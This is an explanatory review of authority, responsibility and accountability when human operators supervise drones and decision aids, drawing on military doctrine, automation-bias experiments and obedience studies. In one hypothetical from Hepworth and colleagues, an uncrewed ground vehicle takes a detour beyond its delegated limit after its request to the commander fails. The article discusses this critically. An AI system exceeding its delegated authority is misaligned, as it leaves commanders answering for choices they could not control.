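# Authority and responsibility in human-robot chains of command: how accountability affects operators' decisions

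## What do authority, responsibility and accountability mean in a human-robot chain of command?

A chain of command is the line along which orders pass down an organisation and reports pass back up. It settles who may decide what, who has which duties and who must answer for the result. Armed forces and emergency services now place machines inside such chains, such as drones that search an area without a pilot, programs that rank possible targets, and warning systems that issue instructions to a crew. The operator, who directly supervises the machine, usually works under a commander who sets the aim and limits of the task. The operator must choose, sometimes within seconds, whether to follow the machine's recommendation or override it. Psychologists, engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether rank, orders and the prospect of having to answer for that choice improve it.

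Suppose an earthquake has brought down part of a town. A rescue commander has one crew with lifting gear. An operator at a screen supervises twenty drones that divide the streets among themselves, combine heat, sound and camera readings, and recommend where to send the crew. The commander has set an aim (reach living people as fast as possible) and a limit (keep the crew away from a leaking gas main). The case is invented, but engineers are building drones like these. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) reviews the ethics of drone swarms for STEADFAST, a Dutch project that develops them for soldiers and first responders.

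### Three terms that can come apart

Authority is the recognised right to decide or to give an order. Responsibility is a duty, assigned in advance, to make sure something is done properly. Accountability is the expectation of having to explain a decision to someone who can reward or punish. The rescue operator may have authority to redirect the crew, responsibility for checking the drones' recommendations, and accountability to the commander, who will ask afterwards why the crew went where it did. In ordinary speech, "responsible" can also mean having caused an outcome (causal responsibility), deserving blame for it (moral responsibility) or being liable for it in law (legal responsibility). These senses need separate names because an operator can help to cause a death while carrying out the assigned duty perfectly.

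The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024), a doctrine written mainly for mid-ranking officers, divides command into three things a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) and two things a commander does (make decisions and lead). *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses this list as the starting point for an argument about military robots. The doctrine also says that responsibility, authority and accountability depend on one another. To bear a responsibility, a person must have the power and ability to do what others expect, based on some recognised authority. Where authority and accountability are both missing, it is "difficult to see how responsibility can exist".

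A few pages later, the same doctrine separates them. Commanders may delegate authority to subordinates but remain accountable for what happens, "regardless of their personal knowledge, contribution or fault". The doctrine presents as a model the head of US Central Command after a 2017 raid in Yemen that killed a serviceman, destroyed an aircraft and caused between four and twelve civilian casualties. He testified publicly that he accepted responsibility for what was and was not done in his region.

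This is stricter than having to explain a decision. The rescue commander can explain the aim and the limit, but may be unable to explain a choice the operator made alone, and under the Australian rule must still answer for it. The Australian Defence Force does not equate answering for a decision with being punished for it. In its view, most errors come from misunderstood expectations or from a gap between what people can do and what their superiors expect. It also holds that heavy enforcement makes people afraid to fail and less willing to take initiative, so its doctrine insists on accountability but accepts that too much of it can make decisions worse.

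Machines can further separate authority from responsibility. The commander can delegate authority to the drones in the sense of letting them choose their own routes. But *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems* (2026), an ergonomics conference paper, argues that nobody can give responsibility to an AI system, so organisations have to design human oversight into the arrangements around it. If that is right, a person remains responsible for every decision that moves to the machine, but may have less say over it than before.

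### Command, control and mission command

Under the Australian definition, command is the lawful authority a person holds over subordinates by rank or assignment. Control is authority over only part of what subordinates do, including how they carry out orders. Hepworth and colleagues interpret this as the difference between leadership and execution. The rescue commander commands by choosing the aim and deciding how much danger the crew may face, and controls by watching the map, taking the operator's reports and correcting the search. Control therefore requires communication in both directions, because the commander needs accurate reports to make good corrections.

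Styles of command differ in how much of the method the commander lays down. At one extreme is prescriptive command, in which information travels up, detailed orders travel down and subordinates comply. At the other is mission command, in which the commander states the purpose, the desired end and the limits, and leaves the method to subordinates. The Prussian army developed mission command, as *Auftragstaktik*, after studying Napoleon's victories at Austerlitz and Jena. It rests on what the Australians call disciplined initiative. When the plan no longer fits, a subordinate has a duty to act within the commander's intent, and neglecting an opportunity deserves harsher censure than an honest error of judgement. The commander still has to check, and the subordinate has to brief the plan back so that both know they mean the same thing.

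In practice, commanders mix the two. Before the attack on Hamel in 1918, the Australian general John Monash gave up his preference for leading with tanks and let his subordinates have the artillery barrage they wanted. Once the fighting began, he insisted that everyone keep to the plan.

The style of command affects how quickly the rescue operator can override the drones. Under mission command, the operator can reject the drones' first choice and send the crew to another building at once, whereas under prescriptive command the operator must ask first while the crew waits. If the commander makes every choice and the operator only radios it to the crew, the operator has become an intermediary, someone who passes on another person's decisions.

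Hepworth and colleagues want to extend mission command to machines. They propose "meaningful human command" in place of the better-known demand for meaningful human control. In their fictional example, a commander orders an uncrewed ground vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital, and to report back if any change of route adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7%. The vehicle sends a request, but the message fails to get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it partway along.

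Because the soldier survives, the story does not address who would have been accountable for a death on the detour. The vehicle had exceeded its delegated limit, and the commander was accountable for a choice they learned of only after it was made. The authors accept that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not carry over to a machine. Their appeal to doctrine is also limited, because the 2024 edition moved away from mission command as the single model and recommends a more prescriptive approach for some work, such as offensive cyber operations, where a mistake could have very serious consequences.

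### Supervising a machine

Engineers call the operator's job supervisory control, which Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define as the human activity of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. They compare the computer that stands between the person and the process to a knowledgeable member of staff. The comparison fits the drones, which fly themselves and reduce thousands of readings to one recommendation. But an operator who relies on the drones, like a supervisor who relies on staff, sees mostly what they pass on.

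The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five roles, and Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, sets out how each can fail in an aircraft. They transfer easily to the rescue:

- Planning: the operator decides which districts matter most, and goes wrong by misjudging how the drones will respond to the plan.
- Teaching: the operator enters the search area. A mistyped boundary may do no harm for an hour, which makes it hard to catch.
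- Monitoring: the operator watches for trouble, a task at which people are rather poor.
- Intervening: the operator steps in, but may not understand what has gone wrong or how to correct it.
- Learning: the operator carries a lesson into the next search, sometimes the wrong one.

Much depends on what happens if the operator does nothing. Under management by consent, the machine cannot act until a person agrees, so the crew stays put until the operator confirms the address. Under management by exception, the machine acts by itself and the person can only stop it. For example, the address might go to the crew after thirty seconds unless the operator cancels. The operator may have the same title, screen and written duty in both cases, but if their attention lapses for a moment, the crew sits idle under management by consent and may go to the wrong building under management by exception.

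*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that pilots strongly preferred management by consent, and the reason they gave most often was control. More than three quarters had been surprised by their automation at some point. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. The survey did not measure how well they flew. However, a person is also least likely to manage a veto when time is short or workload is high.

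### Four cases, and what deciding well means

If the drones recommend the school, and the trapped people are under either the school or the market, there are four possible cases. "Right" and "wrong" describe the operator's choice in each case.

| | People are under the school | People are under the market |
|---|---|---|
| Operator follows the drones | Followed and right: the crew reaches them | Followed and wrong: the crew digs through empty rubble |
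| Operator overrides the drones | Overridden and wrong: the crew leaves the correct building | Overridden and right: the crew reaches them |

Deciding well means following the machine when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, judged on what the operator could know at the time, since good decisions sometimes turn out badly. Suppose the drones' recommendations have been right 80 times in 100, and the operator notices that the school has a dark metal roof that has been in the sun all day and might give a false heat reading. If such roofs appeared in 8 of the 80 right recommendations and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, then only 8 of the 20 recommendations involving a hot roof were right. The chance that this recommendation is right therefore falls from 80% to 40%.

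If both mistakes are equally bad, the operator should override. In 8 of every 20 such cases, the override will be wrong and people will be left under the school. A commander who judged only by results would reprimand the operator for those eight, even though the operator's reasoning was the same in the other twelve.

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods borrowed two terms from signal detection theory to describe separate aspects of an operator's performance. Sensitivity is the ability to tell correct machine solutions from incorrect ones. The response criterion is how much evidence a person wants before accepting or rejecting a solution, given the consequences of each kind of mistake. A count of overrides cannot show which of the two has changed. An operator who notices hot roofs has gained sensitivity, while one who has only become nervous of the drones, and overrides more of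 everything, has moved the criterion and will avoid some bad recommendations but also reject good ones.

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. It produces two kinds of error. The operator makes a commission error by sending the crew to the school because the drones raised an alert there, even though the camera feed clearly showed the sunlit roof. The operator makes an omission error by ignoring the market because the drones raised no alert there, even though a neighbour had radioed in to report knocking.

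*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) counts mistaken reliance on a machine as automation bias only if the contrary evidence was accessible to the operator, and it excludes errors forced by an unreasonable workload or a lack of time. It also separates a weak form, in which the operator never looks at the evidence, from a strong form, in which the operator sees the evidence and still defers to the machine. The weak form resembles negligence, while the strong form is misplaced trust, which telling the operator to look harder would not obviously correct.

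It is not always clear whether information was accessible, however. Olson cites a flight-simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page that would have revealed an error missed it, because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers. Whether the pilots were careless or the display was poor is partly a matter of judgement. Operators can also trust automation too little. People who have seen an algorithm err may reject its advice even where it outperforms them, a tendency that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss as algorithm aversion. An operator frightened out of automation bias could develop this aversion instead.

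### Answering for what one cannot affect

The definitions so far assume that the operator is able to decide. Woods pointed out in 1985 that computer advice could take away that ability. He imagined an expert system that asks its user for data, works out a solution and presents it. The user is responsible for the outcome and may in principle overrule the computer, but has taken no part in the reasoning and in practice can only accept or reject the solution. Woods called this danger a responsibility-authority double bind. Users either reject everything, finding grounds to call the machine unreliable, or stop deciding, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. He noted that people who refer a problem to a human specialist usually hand over both authority and responsibility, whereas users of the expert system hand over only authority.

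*Behind Human Error*, a 1990s study of accidents in complex systems, explains that critics can later fault an operator either for rejecting a machine's advice that proves correct or for following advice that proves inadequate. They can even fault an operator who rightly distrusted the machine but then failed to solve the problem unaided. The rescue operator would be in that last position if they correctly overrode the drones but picked a third building that was also empty.

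This bind can also arise without a computer. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, managers at one American nuclear plant required staff to follow every written procedure word for word. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory, so staff could be wrong whether they followed them or not, and as licensed professionals they could face personal fines. They coped by building what the sociologist Larry Hirschhorn called a covert work system, which one worker described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". According to *Behind Human Error*, the limited research on splitting authority from responsibility consistently finds that organisations that do so cope poorly with surprises.

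Operators may have formal authority but too little information or time to use it well. In the 2003 Iraq war, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, the operators could veto the computer's solution but had only ten seconds to do so. Their displays were confusing and often incorrect, and they lacked training in a complex system that acted unless they intervened.

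Longo anticipates the same pattern in drone swarms, where operators may keep formal responsibility but lose the practical means to interrupt or dissent. Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, he says effective oversight requires four things: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. If the rescue operator has only a cancel button, a bare score of "87% likely" and ten seconds, their power to change what happens is doubtful and they lack the relevant knowledge, however conscientious they are.

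## Does accountability make operators check the machine?

Experiments since the 1990s, mostly with students, have produced conflicting results on whether accountability makes people check a machine more. An operator with ten seconds and a confusing display cannot check much, however strictly a commander holds them to account, so psychologists remove those obstacles in the laboratory. They give participants accurate instruments and full freedom to ignore the machine, then tell a randomly chosen half that they will have to explain their decisions. If that half checks more and makes fewer mistakes, the expectation of having to explain is the likely cause.

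### How far people rely on an aid that can fail

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka measured how often people make automation errors without any special accountability. She had 80 students complete eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed one button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map and others when a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions about another six. Skitka told the students with the aid that it could fail in both ways, and that their map and gauges were always accurate.

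Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have caught each one by checking the map or gauges. Only one student resisted all six, and nearly a quarter obeyed every one.

Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. Based on Skitka's averages, the aid gave them about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked properly and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. Accountability therefore has to help people recognize the twelve failures, because if it only made them more suspicious of every recommendation, they could lose more correct responses than they gained.

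The students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, so overestimating it does not explain their errors. Errors were more common among students who agreed afterwards that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the map and gauges. Someone who thinks this way sees watching the gauges as the machine's job, and being accountable for the result might make them see it as their own again. The correlation is only suggestive, because students who had neglected the gauges may have adopted this view afterwards to explain why.

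In a second experiment, with 144 students and the same kind of task, Skitka told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they had to. A third group was given the same order and an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Students who were told they could verify obeyed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, and those who were told they had to obeyed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who had also learned about the errors obeyed 2.59. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen did not help, nor did adding a second crew member, and none of these measures reduced omission errors.

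An order to verify gives a person a responsibility. Other experiments added accountability by warning participants that they would have to explain how they had carried out the order, but Skitka did not give the students this warning.

### Answering for accuracy or for speed

Research on how people judge one another gave reason to hope that accountability would make operators check the machine. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people who expected to justify their judgements gave less weight to the information they received first and thought in more complex ways. Cummings points out that this work involved no automation, so it could not show whether accountability would make someone check a gauge.

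Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 2000, again with simulated flights. According to Cummings, participants who had to justify both their strategies and their results made fewer omission and commission errors, and performed better overall, than participants who did not have to justify anything.

The benefit appeared when people had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Answering for response speed or for following the moving target did not bring the same improvement. This makes sense because people have to check the aid against the gauges to decide accurately, but can respond fastest by obeying it. A rescue commander who asks only how quickly the crew set off gives the operator a reason to accept the drones' first recommendation.

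Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* that people who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance made fewer automation errors in a simulated cockpit. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because people who feel accountable are not necessarily those an experimenter has told to expect questions.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, tested students and commercial pilots on simulated flight tasks. In both groups, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But the accountability that the experimenters imposed on the pilots did not significantly affect their performance. The pilots' results differed only when the researchers compared them afterwards by how accountable they said they had felt.

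That comparison cannot show that feeling accountable causes pilots to check. Random assignment spreads careful and careless pilots across both groups, so a difference between the groups probably comes from what the experimenter did. Grouping pilots by how accountable they felt does not spread them this way. A conscientious pilot may both check the instruments and feel accountable, in which case making a careless pilot feel accountable might change nothing. Checking could instead have influenced how pilots described themselves, since those who had just checked everything could easily say they felt accountable, while those who had skipped checks might be less inclined to. Pilots also tended to remember expected cues that had not been there, so their recollections were not very reliable.

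The pilots may also have felt accountable before the experiment began. Airline pilots can lose their licences, and their employers investigate mistakes. A researcher's request for an explanation is minor by comparison. If so, accountability could matter a great deal to pilots and the experiment would still find no effect, because both groups of pilots already had plenty of it. Operators in an army or a fire service are more like the pilots than the students in this respect.

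The aid's reliability may matter too. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 undergraduates a simulated combat identification task, in which a mistake can mean attacking one's own side or failing to recognise an enemy. Some had an aid that was right 80% of the time, and others had one that was right 60%. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers had made accountable.

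An aid that is wrong in two cases out of five gives a careful person many mistakes to catch. If the aid were wrong only once in a thousand cases, an accountable operator might check for weeks and find nothing, and no experiment described here lasted long enough to show whether the checking would continue. The accountable students may have made fewer errors because they examined the targets more closely, or simply because they rejected more of the aid's advice, which would hurt performance with a good aid.

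### Feeling responsible without checking more

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested the question in an office task instead of a cockpit. Its 93 participants, nine in ten of them full-time students, acted as recruiters. A dashboard, which they believed used artificial intelligence, rated ten applicants for each of two jobs, and participants had to choose the best five. For each job, the researchers planted three mistakes. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it failed to recognise an academic title. Participants could choose straight from the overview, but they had to open the applicants' individual pages to find the mistakes. They could also read transcripts of applicants answering a chatbot's questions about their personality.

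All participants received basic instructions. Some also read that similar systems make errors and that checking all the relevant information was essential. Others read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning, though the researchers never asked any.

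| Average for each group | Basic instructions only | Told of their responsibility | Told of possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they checked because they felt responsible (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 3.50 | 2.70 |
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 10.5 | 15.2 |
| Seconds spent on transcripts, second job | 15 | 18 | 32 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.16 | 4.39 |
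| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.19 | 4.39 |

Participants who read about their responsibility were more likely to say that it had led them to check the dashboard. But according to the software's log of clicks and page visits, they did not check significantly more than the group with basic instructions. This gap between what people reported and what they did is another reason to be cautious about pilots who describe themselves as accountable.

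The warning about errors significantly increased some kinds of checking, including the two in the table. Most of the other measures also rose, but not by enough to rule out chance. Kupfer and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the number of suitable applicants chosen. All three groups averaged more than four out of five, so there was little room to improve. For the second job, the warned participants also spent some of their extra effort in the wrong place, reading more of the chatbot transcripts when the planted mistakes were visible on the applicants' own pages.

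Kupfer and colleagues offer two explanations for why responsibility had so little effect. The first is that accountability may improve performance only when people answer for how they decide, whereas their participants answered for the result. This fits poorly with the instructions, which said there would be questions about participants' reasoning. The second, more convincing explanation is that volunteers already expect to be evaluated, so the group with basic instructions probably felt accountable too. The researchers also excluded four people who had finished both tasks unusually fast. This is a common way to remove participants who are not trying, but in a study of automation bias it may also remove some of the people who most readily accept the screen's recommendations.

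In both Skitka's second experiment and this one, an order to verify had no detectable effect on its own, while information about how the machine goes wrong had some effect. The order only gives people a motive to look, whereas the information also helps them decide when to look and what to look for.

### When accountability changes what people aim for

People who expect an interview may change their goals as well as their effort. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) asked 40 students to work alongside a computer agent instead of supervising it. Wilkins (2019) details the same experiment in a master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*. Each student ran a simulated hospital while the agent ran another. Students could keep their doctors, nurses and surgeons for their own patients or lend them to the agent,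 which lent staff back much as the student had lent to it.

Half the students read that an expert would interview them afterwards and ask them to justify their strategy. The researcher falsely told the other half that a hard drive had failed and that no data was being collected. The accountable students lent an average of 13.9 members of staff, compared with 9.25 in the other group, and took longer over their decisions. They treated fewer patients themselves (79.6 versus 82.6), while their agents treated more (57.95 versus 53.2). The combined totals of 137.55 and 135.8 patients did not differ significantly.

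Whether the accountable students decided worse depends on whether their job was to serve one hospital or both. Wilkins reads the sharing as a sign that they were more engaged with the whole system. They may also have shared because generosity is easier to defend in an interview than hoarding surgeons. The agent made no recommendations that a student could check, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about automation bias. But it shows that an announced interview can change behaviour even with no evident superior in the room. The researcher posed as an assistant who knew little about the study. Part of the effect may have come from the story told to the other half of the students, who believed that nobody was recording anything.

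A commander who holds operators accountable may improve the wrong part of their performance. If the rescue operator expects to be asked how fairly the crew divided its time between districts, they may send the crew to a district where it is less likely to find anyone alive.

### Judging how people decide, or how things turn out

A commander can hold an operator accountable for how they made a decision or for its result. Under process accountability, people expect to justify how they reached a decision, whatever the result, while under outcome accountability they expect to be judged only on the result. The students in the 2000 flight experiment had to justify both their strategies and their results, so their improvement doesn't show which kind of accountability works better.

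Psychologists have mostly favoured process accountability. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reviews earlier experiments in which people who answered for outcomes became more committed to failing investments, thought in less complex ways or made poorer decisions. The usual explanation is that outcome accountability adds pressure but no guidance. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, who published one of these experiments in 1996, compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a batter. Process accountability directs attention to what people can control, such as which evidence they look at and whether they consider an alternative. It also protects someone who decided well but was unlucky.

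Chang and colleagues object that nearly all of this evidence came from single sessions, in fairly stable tasks where the experimenters already knew the right answer and the best way to reach it. Under those conditions, a good method reliably leads to a good result, and people lose little by following it. When the situation changes, the approved method may be out of date, and people who are accountable only for following it have little reason to notice.

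They tested this in a ten-month forecasting tournament that began in August 2014 and was sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services. The 1,850 forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015, and could revise their answers as events developed. All of them took the same training in good forecasting practice. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process, or both equally.

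Scoring a process is harder than scoring a result. Half of each process score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years of the tournament, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. For the other half, trained forecasters outside the experiment rated how useful each written explanation was and how well it applied the training.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a person gave and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance and it occurs, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 2. When Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group, the group accountable for outcomes scored 0.277, the group accountable for both outcomes and process scored 0.297, and the group accountable for process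 alone scored 0.330. On a question with two possible answers, the difference between the outcome and process groups is roughly the difference between always giving the correct answer a 63% chance and always giving it 59%. The gap widened over the season, as one would expect if people accountable for outcomes were learning from them.

This seriously challenges the preference for process, but the advantage was modest. It was smaller among individual forecasters than in the group averages, and on one of the two accuracy measures it was not significant overall. Individuals accountable for both process and outcomes did as well as those accountable for outcomes alone. People accountable for outcomes also saw their accuracy scores whenever a question closed, about three times a month, while those accountable for process learned what had happened but did not get a detailed breakdown of their accuracy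 until the season ended. Some of the difference may therefore come from better information about their mistakes.

Chang and colleagues also compared outcome accountability (a score of 0.282) with no accountability (0.411). That gap is much larger, but they acknowledge that forecasters were not randomly assigned to the unaccountable group. Its members also received no training or feedback. The lack of training probably explains little of the gap, because untrained forecasters who were accountable for outcomes did about as well as trained ones. The lack of feedback could explain more.

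Process accountability had one clear advantage for organisations where people brief one another. Forecasters who answered for their process wrote explanations that led readers to revise their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, against 8.2% for forecasters who answered for outcomes. Readers who revised became more accurate in 85% of cases, whichever group the writer came from. People who must defend their reasoning seem to write it down in a form that others can use. A commander with a dozen operators might accept slightly worse individual judgements in exchange for reports that inform everyone else better.

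None of the forecasters was supervising a machine, and they had far more to learn from than most operators do, because every question in the tournament ended with a clear answer. The rescue operator may never find out whether anyone was alive under the building the crew passed over. Even when results are known, they depend heavily on chance. A sound override can still fail, as with the hot metal roofs, so a commander would need many similar cases to tell a good operator from a lucky one. Outcome accountability suits work with frequent, unambiguous results. For rare emergencies, the case for asking how the operator decided remains stronger, provided someone updates the approved method when conditions change.

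### When accountability seems to work

Accountability is most likely to improve checking when people know before they decide that they will have to answer for accuracy. An unexpected demand to explain a decision afterwards comes too late to change what they checked. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which found that the benefits were usually greatest when people learned of their accountability before deciding and did not know who their audience would be.

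A chain of command usually meets the timing condition but not the audience condition. The rescue operator knows at the start of the shift that the commander will ask questions, but also knows the commander, and may know that the commander argued for buying the drones. The operator can then prepare for the interview by working out which answer the commander would like to hear, without examining the evidence. Fear of blame could also discourage the operator from examining the evidence if following the drones seems easier to defend than overriding them.

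Operators' limited attention also restricts how much accountability can increase checking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed earlier studies and concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Skitka's students were in this position, since they had to work a joystick while watching gauges. Accountability can persuade operators to divide their attention differently, but an operator who is already fully occupied could check the drones more thoroughly only by neglecting the radio or the map.

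Accountability is also likely to have less effect on people who already feel that they must answer for their work, which may be why it did not change the pilots' performance. A student with nothing at stake does not normally expect to be interviewed about their decisions, but a fire officer or a soldier already expects questions. Stressing accountability in general terms may achieve little with such people, while telling them exactly what they will have to explain could still redirect their effort. This is an inference from the difference between being accountable for accuracy and being accountable for speed, and none of these experiments tested it on professionals.

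There is even less evidence for current AI. Romeo and Conti (2025) observe in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* that research on automation bias in workplaces that use modern AI remains limited, and no one appears to have directly repeated the flight experiments with a current AI system. The older aids announced an event or recommended a button, so a student who had to justify a response needed to look at the gauges to find a reason. A current system can supply a fluent justification along with its recommendation. An operator who expects to explain a decision could repeat that justification to the commander and sound well prepared without having checked anything. Process accountability would then encourage checking only if the commander asked what evidence the operator had examined apart from the machine's explanation.

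## Does a chain of command weaken the sense of responsibility?

People who expect to answer for a decision have a reason to check the machine, but that reason is weaker if they see the decision as someone else's. A chain of command makes it easy to see it that way, because one person makes the decision, another carries it out, and an intermediary does neither. In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram found that 65% of his volunteers obeyed orders to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. When another person delivered the shocks, 92.5% of the volunteers complied.

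Since 2016, the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and various collaborators have used real but mild shocks to study how orders change the way people experience their own actions, which Milgram could not learn by counting who obeyed.

### Five cents a shock

Volunteers take part in pairs or groups of three and take turns in different roles. Researchers attach electrodes to the victim's hand and raise the current until it is mildly painful. Another volunteer chooses between two keys, one that shocks the victim and earns the person pressing it €0.05, and one that does neither. In some rounds this volunteer chooses freely, and in others they receive an order before every press. Everyone has watched the others consent and knows that the shocks are real.

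Afterwards, the volunteers rate how responsible they felt, usually as a percentage. Because people may report whatever sounds decent, the researchers also use an indirect measure called temporal binding. Each press causes a tone less than a second later, and the volunteer estimates the gap. People tend to judge the gap as shorter when they chose to move than when, for example, a magnetic pulse to the brain moved their finger. The researchers therefore treat a short estimate as a sign of a strong sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its effects. Some experiments also record how the volunteer's brain responds to seeing the victim's hand twitch.

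### Giving orders and taking them

If people feel less responsible when they obey, their responsibility might pass to whoever gave the order, or it might disappear. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, tested this with 36 women in groups of three. In each group, one woman was the commander, one was the executor, who pressed the keys, and one was the victim. In some rounds the commander told the executor what to do. In others the commander watched while the executor decided.

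The ratings suggest that responsibility passes upwards. Executors rated their responsibility at 89% when they chose freely and 41% when they took orders, while commanders who gave orders rated theirs at 81.5%. The time estimates do not show sense of agency passing to the commander in the same way. Executors judged the gap between action and outcome at 437 milliseconds when they were free and 487 when they obeyed, which implies a weaker sense of agency under orders. But commanders judged it at 477 milliseconds when they gave the order and 475 when they only watched, which suggests that giving the order did not strengthen their sense of agency.

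The commanders may have felt little agency because they only spoke their orders. In a second experiment, with 33 women, commanders sent orders by pressing a key and estimated the time between their own keypress and the tone. Their estimates still did not differ between orders the executor had to obey and orders she could ignore. This test was less sensitive, because the interval now included the executor's reaction time.

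The commanders' ratings, however, averaged 90% when the executor had to obey, 64% when a computer replaced the commander's choice with a random instruction, and 42% when the executor could refuse. Caspar and colleagues suspect that commanders report high responsibility because they know they ought to feel it. That may be part of the explanation, but the ratings also follow the amount of control the commanders had, as one would expect if people were judging sensibly. An executor who claims 41% of the responsibility for an order she had no part in choosing may be judging fairly, so a low rating does not prove that the hierarchy has weakened anyone's conscience.

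### Ordering a robot, ordering a human and relaying an order

Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, compared three positions that closely match those in a human-robot chain of command. The volunteer never delivered the shocks directly. As a commander, the volunteer heard "you can decide" and then ordered either a human or a robot executor to shock or not to shock the victim. As an intermediary, the volunteer passed on the experimenter's order to a human executor. The volunteer could see both the victim's hand and the executor pressing the button on a screen, and earned €0.05 for every shock in all three positions.

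The researchers ran two main studies. In the first, 40 people did the task in a brain scanner, which tracks changes in blood flow. In the second, 48 people wore scalp electrodes that record the brain's electrical activity, a technique called EEG. EEG is worse than a scanner at locating activity but much better at timing it.

| Average for each position | Commanding a robot | Commanding a human | Relaying an order to a human |
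|---|---|---|---|
| Rated responsibility, scanner study | 82% | 81% | 56.2% |
| Rated responsibility, EEG study | 86.2% | 75.6% | 55.8% |
| Shocks sent in 60 rounds, scanner study | 24.13 | 24.34 | 24.63 |
| Shocks sent in 60 rounds, EEG study | 22.56 | 22.46 | 27.54 |
| Early brain response to pain, EEG study (microvolts) | 8.5 | 5.1 | 5.4 |

In both studies, people felt less responsible when they relayed an order than when they gave one. The drop was between 20 and 30 percentage points and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The shock counts for intermediaries are harder to interpret, because the experimenter ordered a shock in 30 of the 60 rounds. The higher figure in the EEG study mostly reflects obedience to those orders and would have been different with a different set of orders. Ten volunteers in each study refused to pass on some of the orders to shock.

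The two studies had different results for robots. In the scanner study, people felt about equally responsible whether a robot or a human carried out their order. In the EEG study, they felt about ten points more responsible with the robot, and they had a stronger early brain response to the victim's pain (the P3, a voltage peak roughly 0.4 seconds after the shock). Time estimates in the EEG study did not differ among the three positions, so by that measure commanders had no more sense of agency than intermediaries.

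The scanner study found no difference in brain response between the three positions either, but this does not contradict the EEG result. Only 23 people provided usable scans, enough to reliably detect a large effect but not a moderate one like those in the EEG study. The shock also came several seconds after the order, whereas in the EEG study it came within about a second. A long delay may itself make people feel less involved.

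Caspar and colleagues explain the robot result by saying that people can share blame with a human executor but not with a robot. A smaller follow-up gave this some support. With a robot as the executor in both conditions, commanders had a P3 response of 4.2 microvolts and intermediaries had one of 2 microvolts. The follow-up also addressed the possibility that the brain was responding to the twitch of the victim's fingers rather than to the pain. This time the harmless shocks also made the fingers move, and the painful ones still produced a stronger response.

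The explanation fits less well when the executor is human. People who relayed an order felt about 20 points less responsible than people who gave one, yet their P3 responses were almost the same. The researchers suggest that once there is a human to share responsibility with, the brain responds the same way to deciding and relaying. That is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. Another possibility is that the P3 response does not follow felt responsibility very closely.

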